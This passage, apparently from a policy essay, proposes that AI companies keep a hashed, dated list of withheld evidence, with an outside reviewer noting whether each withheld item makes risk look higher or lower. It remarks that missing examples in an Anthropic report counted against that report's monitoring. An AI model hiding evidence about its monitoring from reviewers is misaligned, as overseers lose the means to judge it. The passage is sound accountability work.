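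Each entry on the withheld list would give the reason for withholding the file, a hash of the file and a date for reconsidering the decision. The hash lets people check that a file released later is the one the reviewers saw. Files withheld to protect commercial secrets should have early dates, because companies replace their models within months.

An outside reviewer would fill in one more field, saying whether the withheld item makes the risk look higher or lower than the public evidence does. The company shouldn't fill it in, because it has an interest in the answer. If Anthropic's August report had included this field, readers would have known from the start that the missing examples counted against the monitoring.
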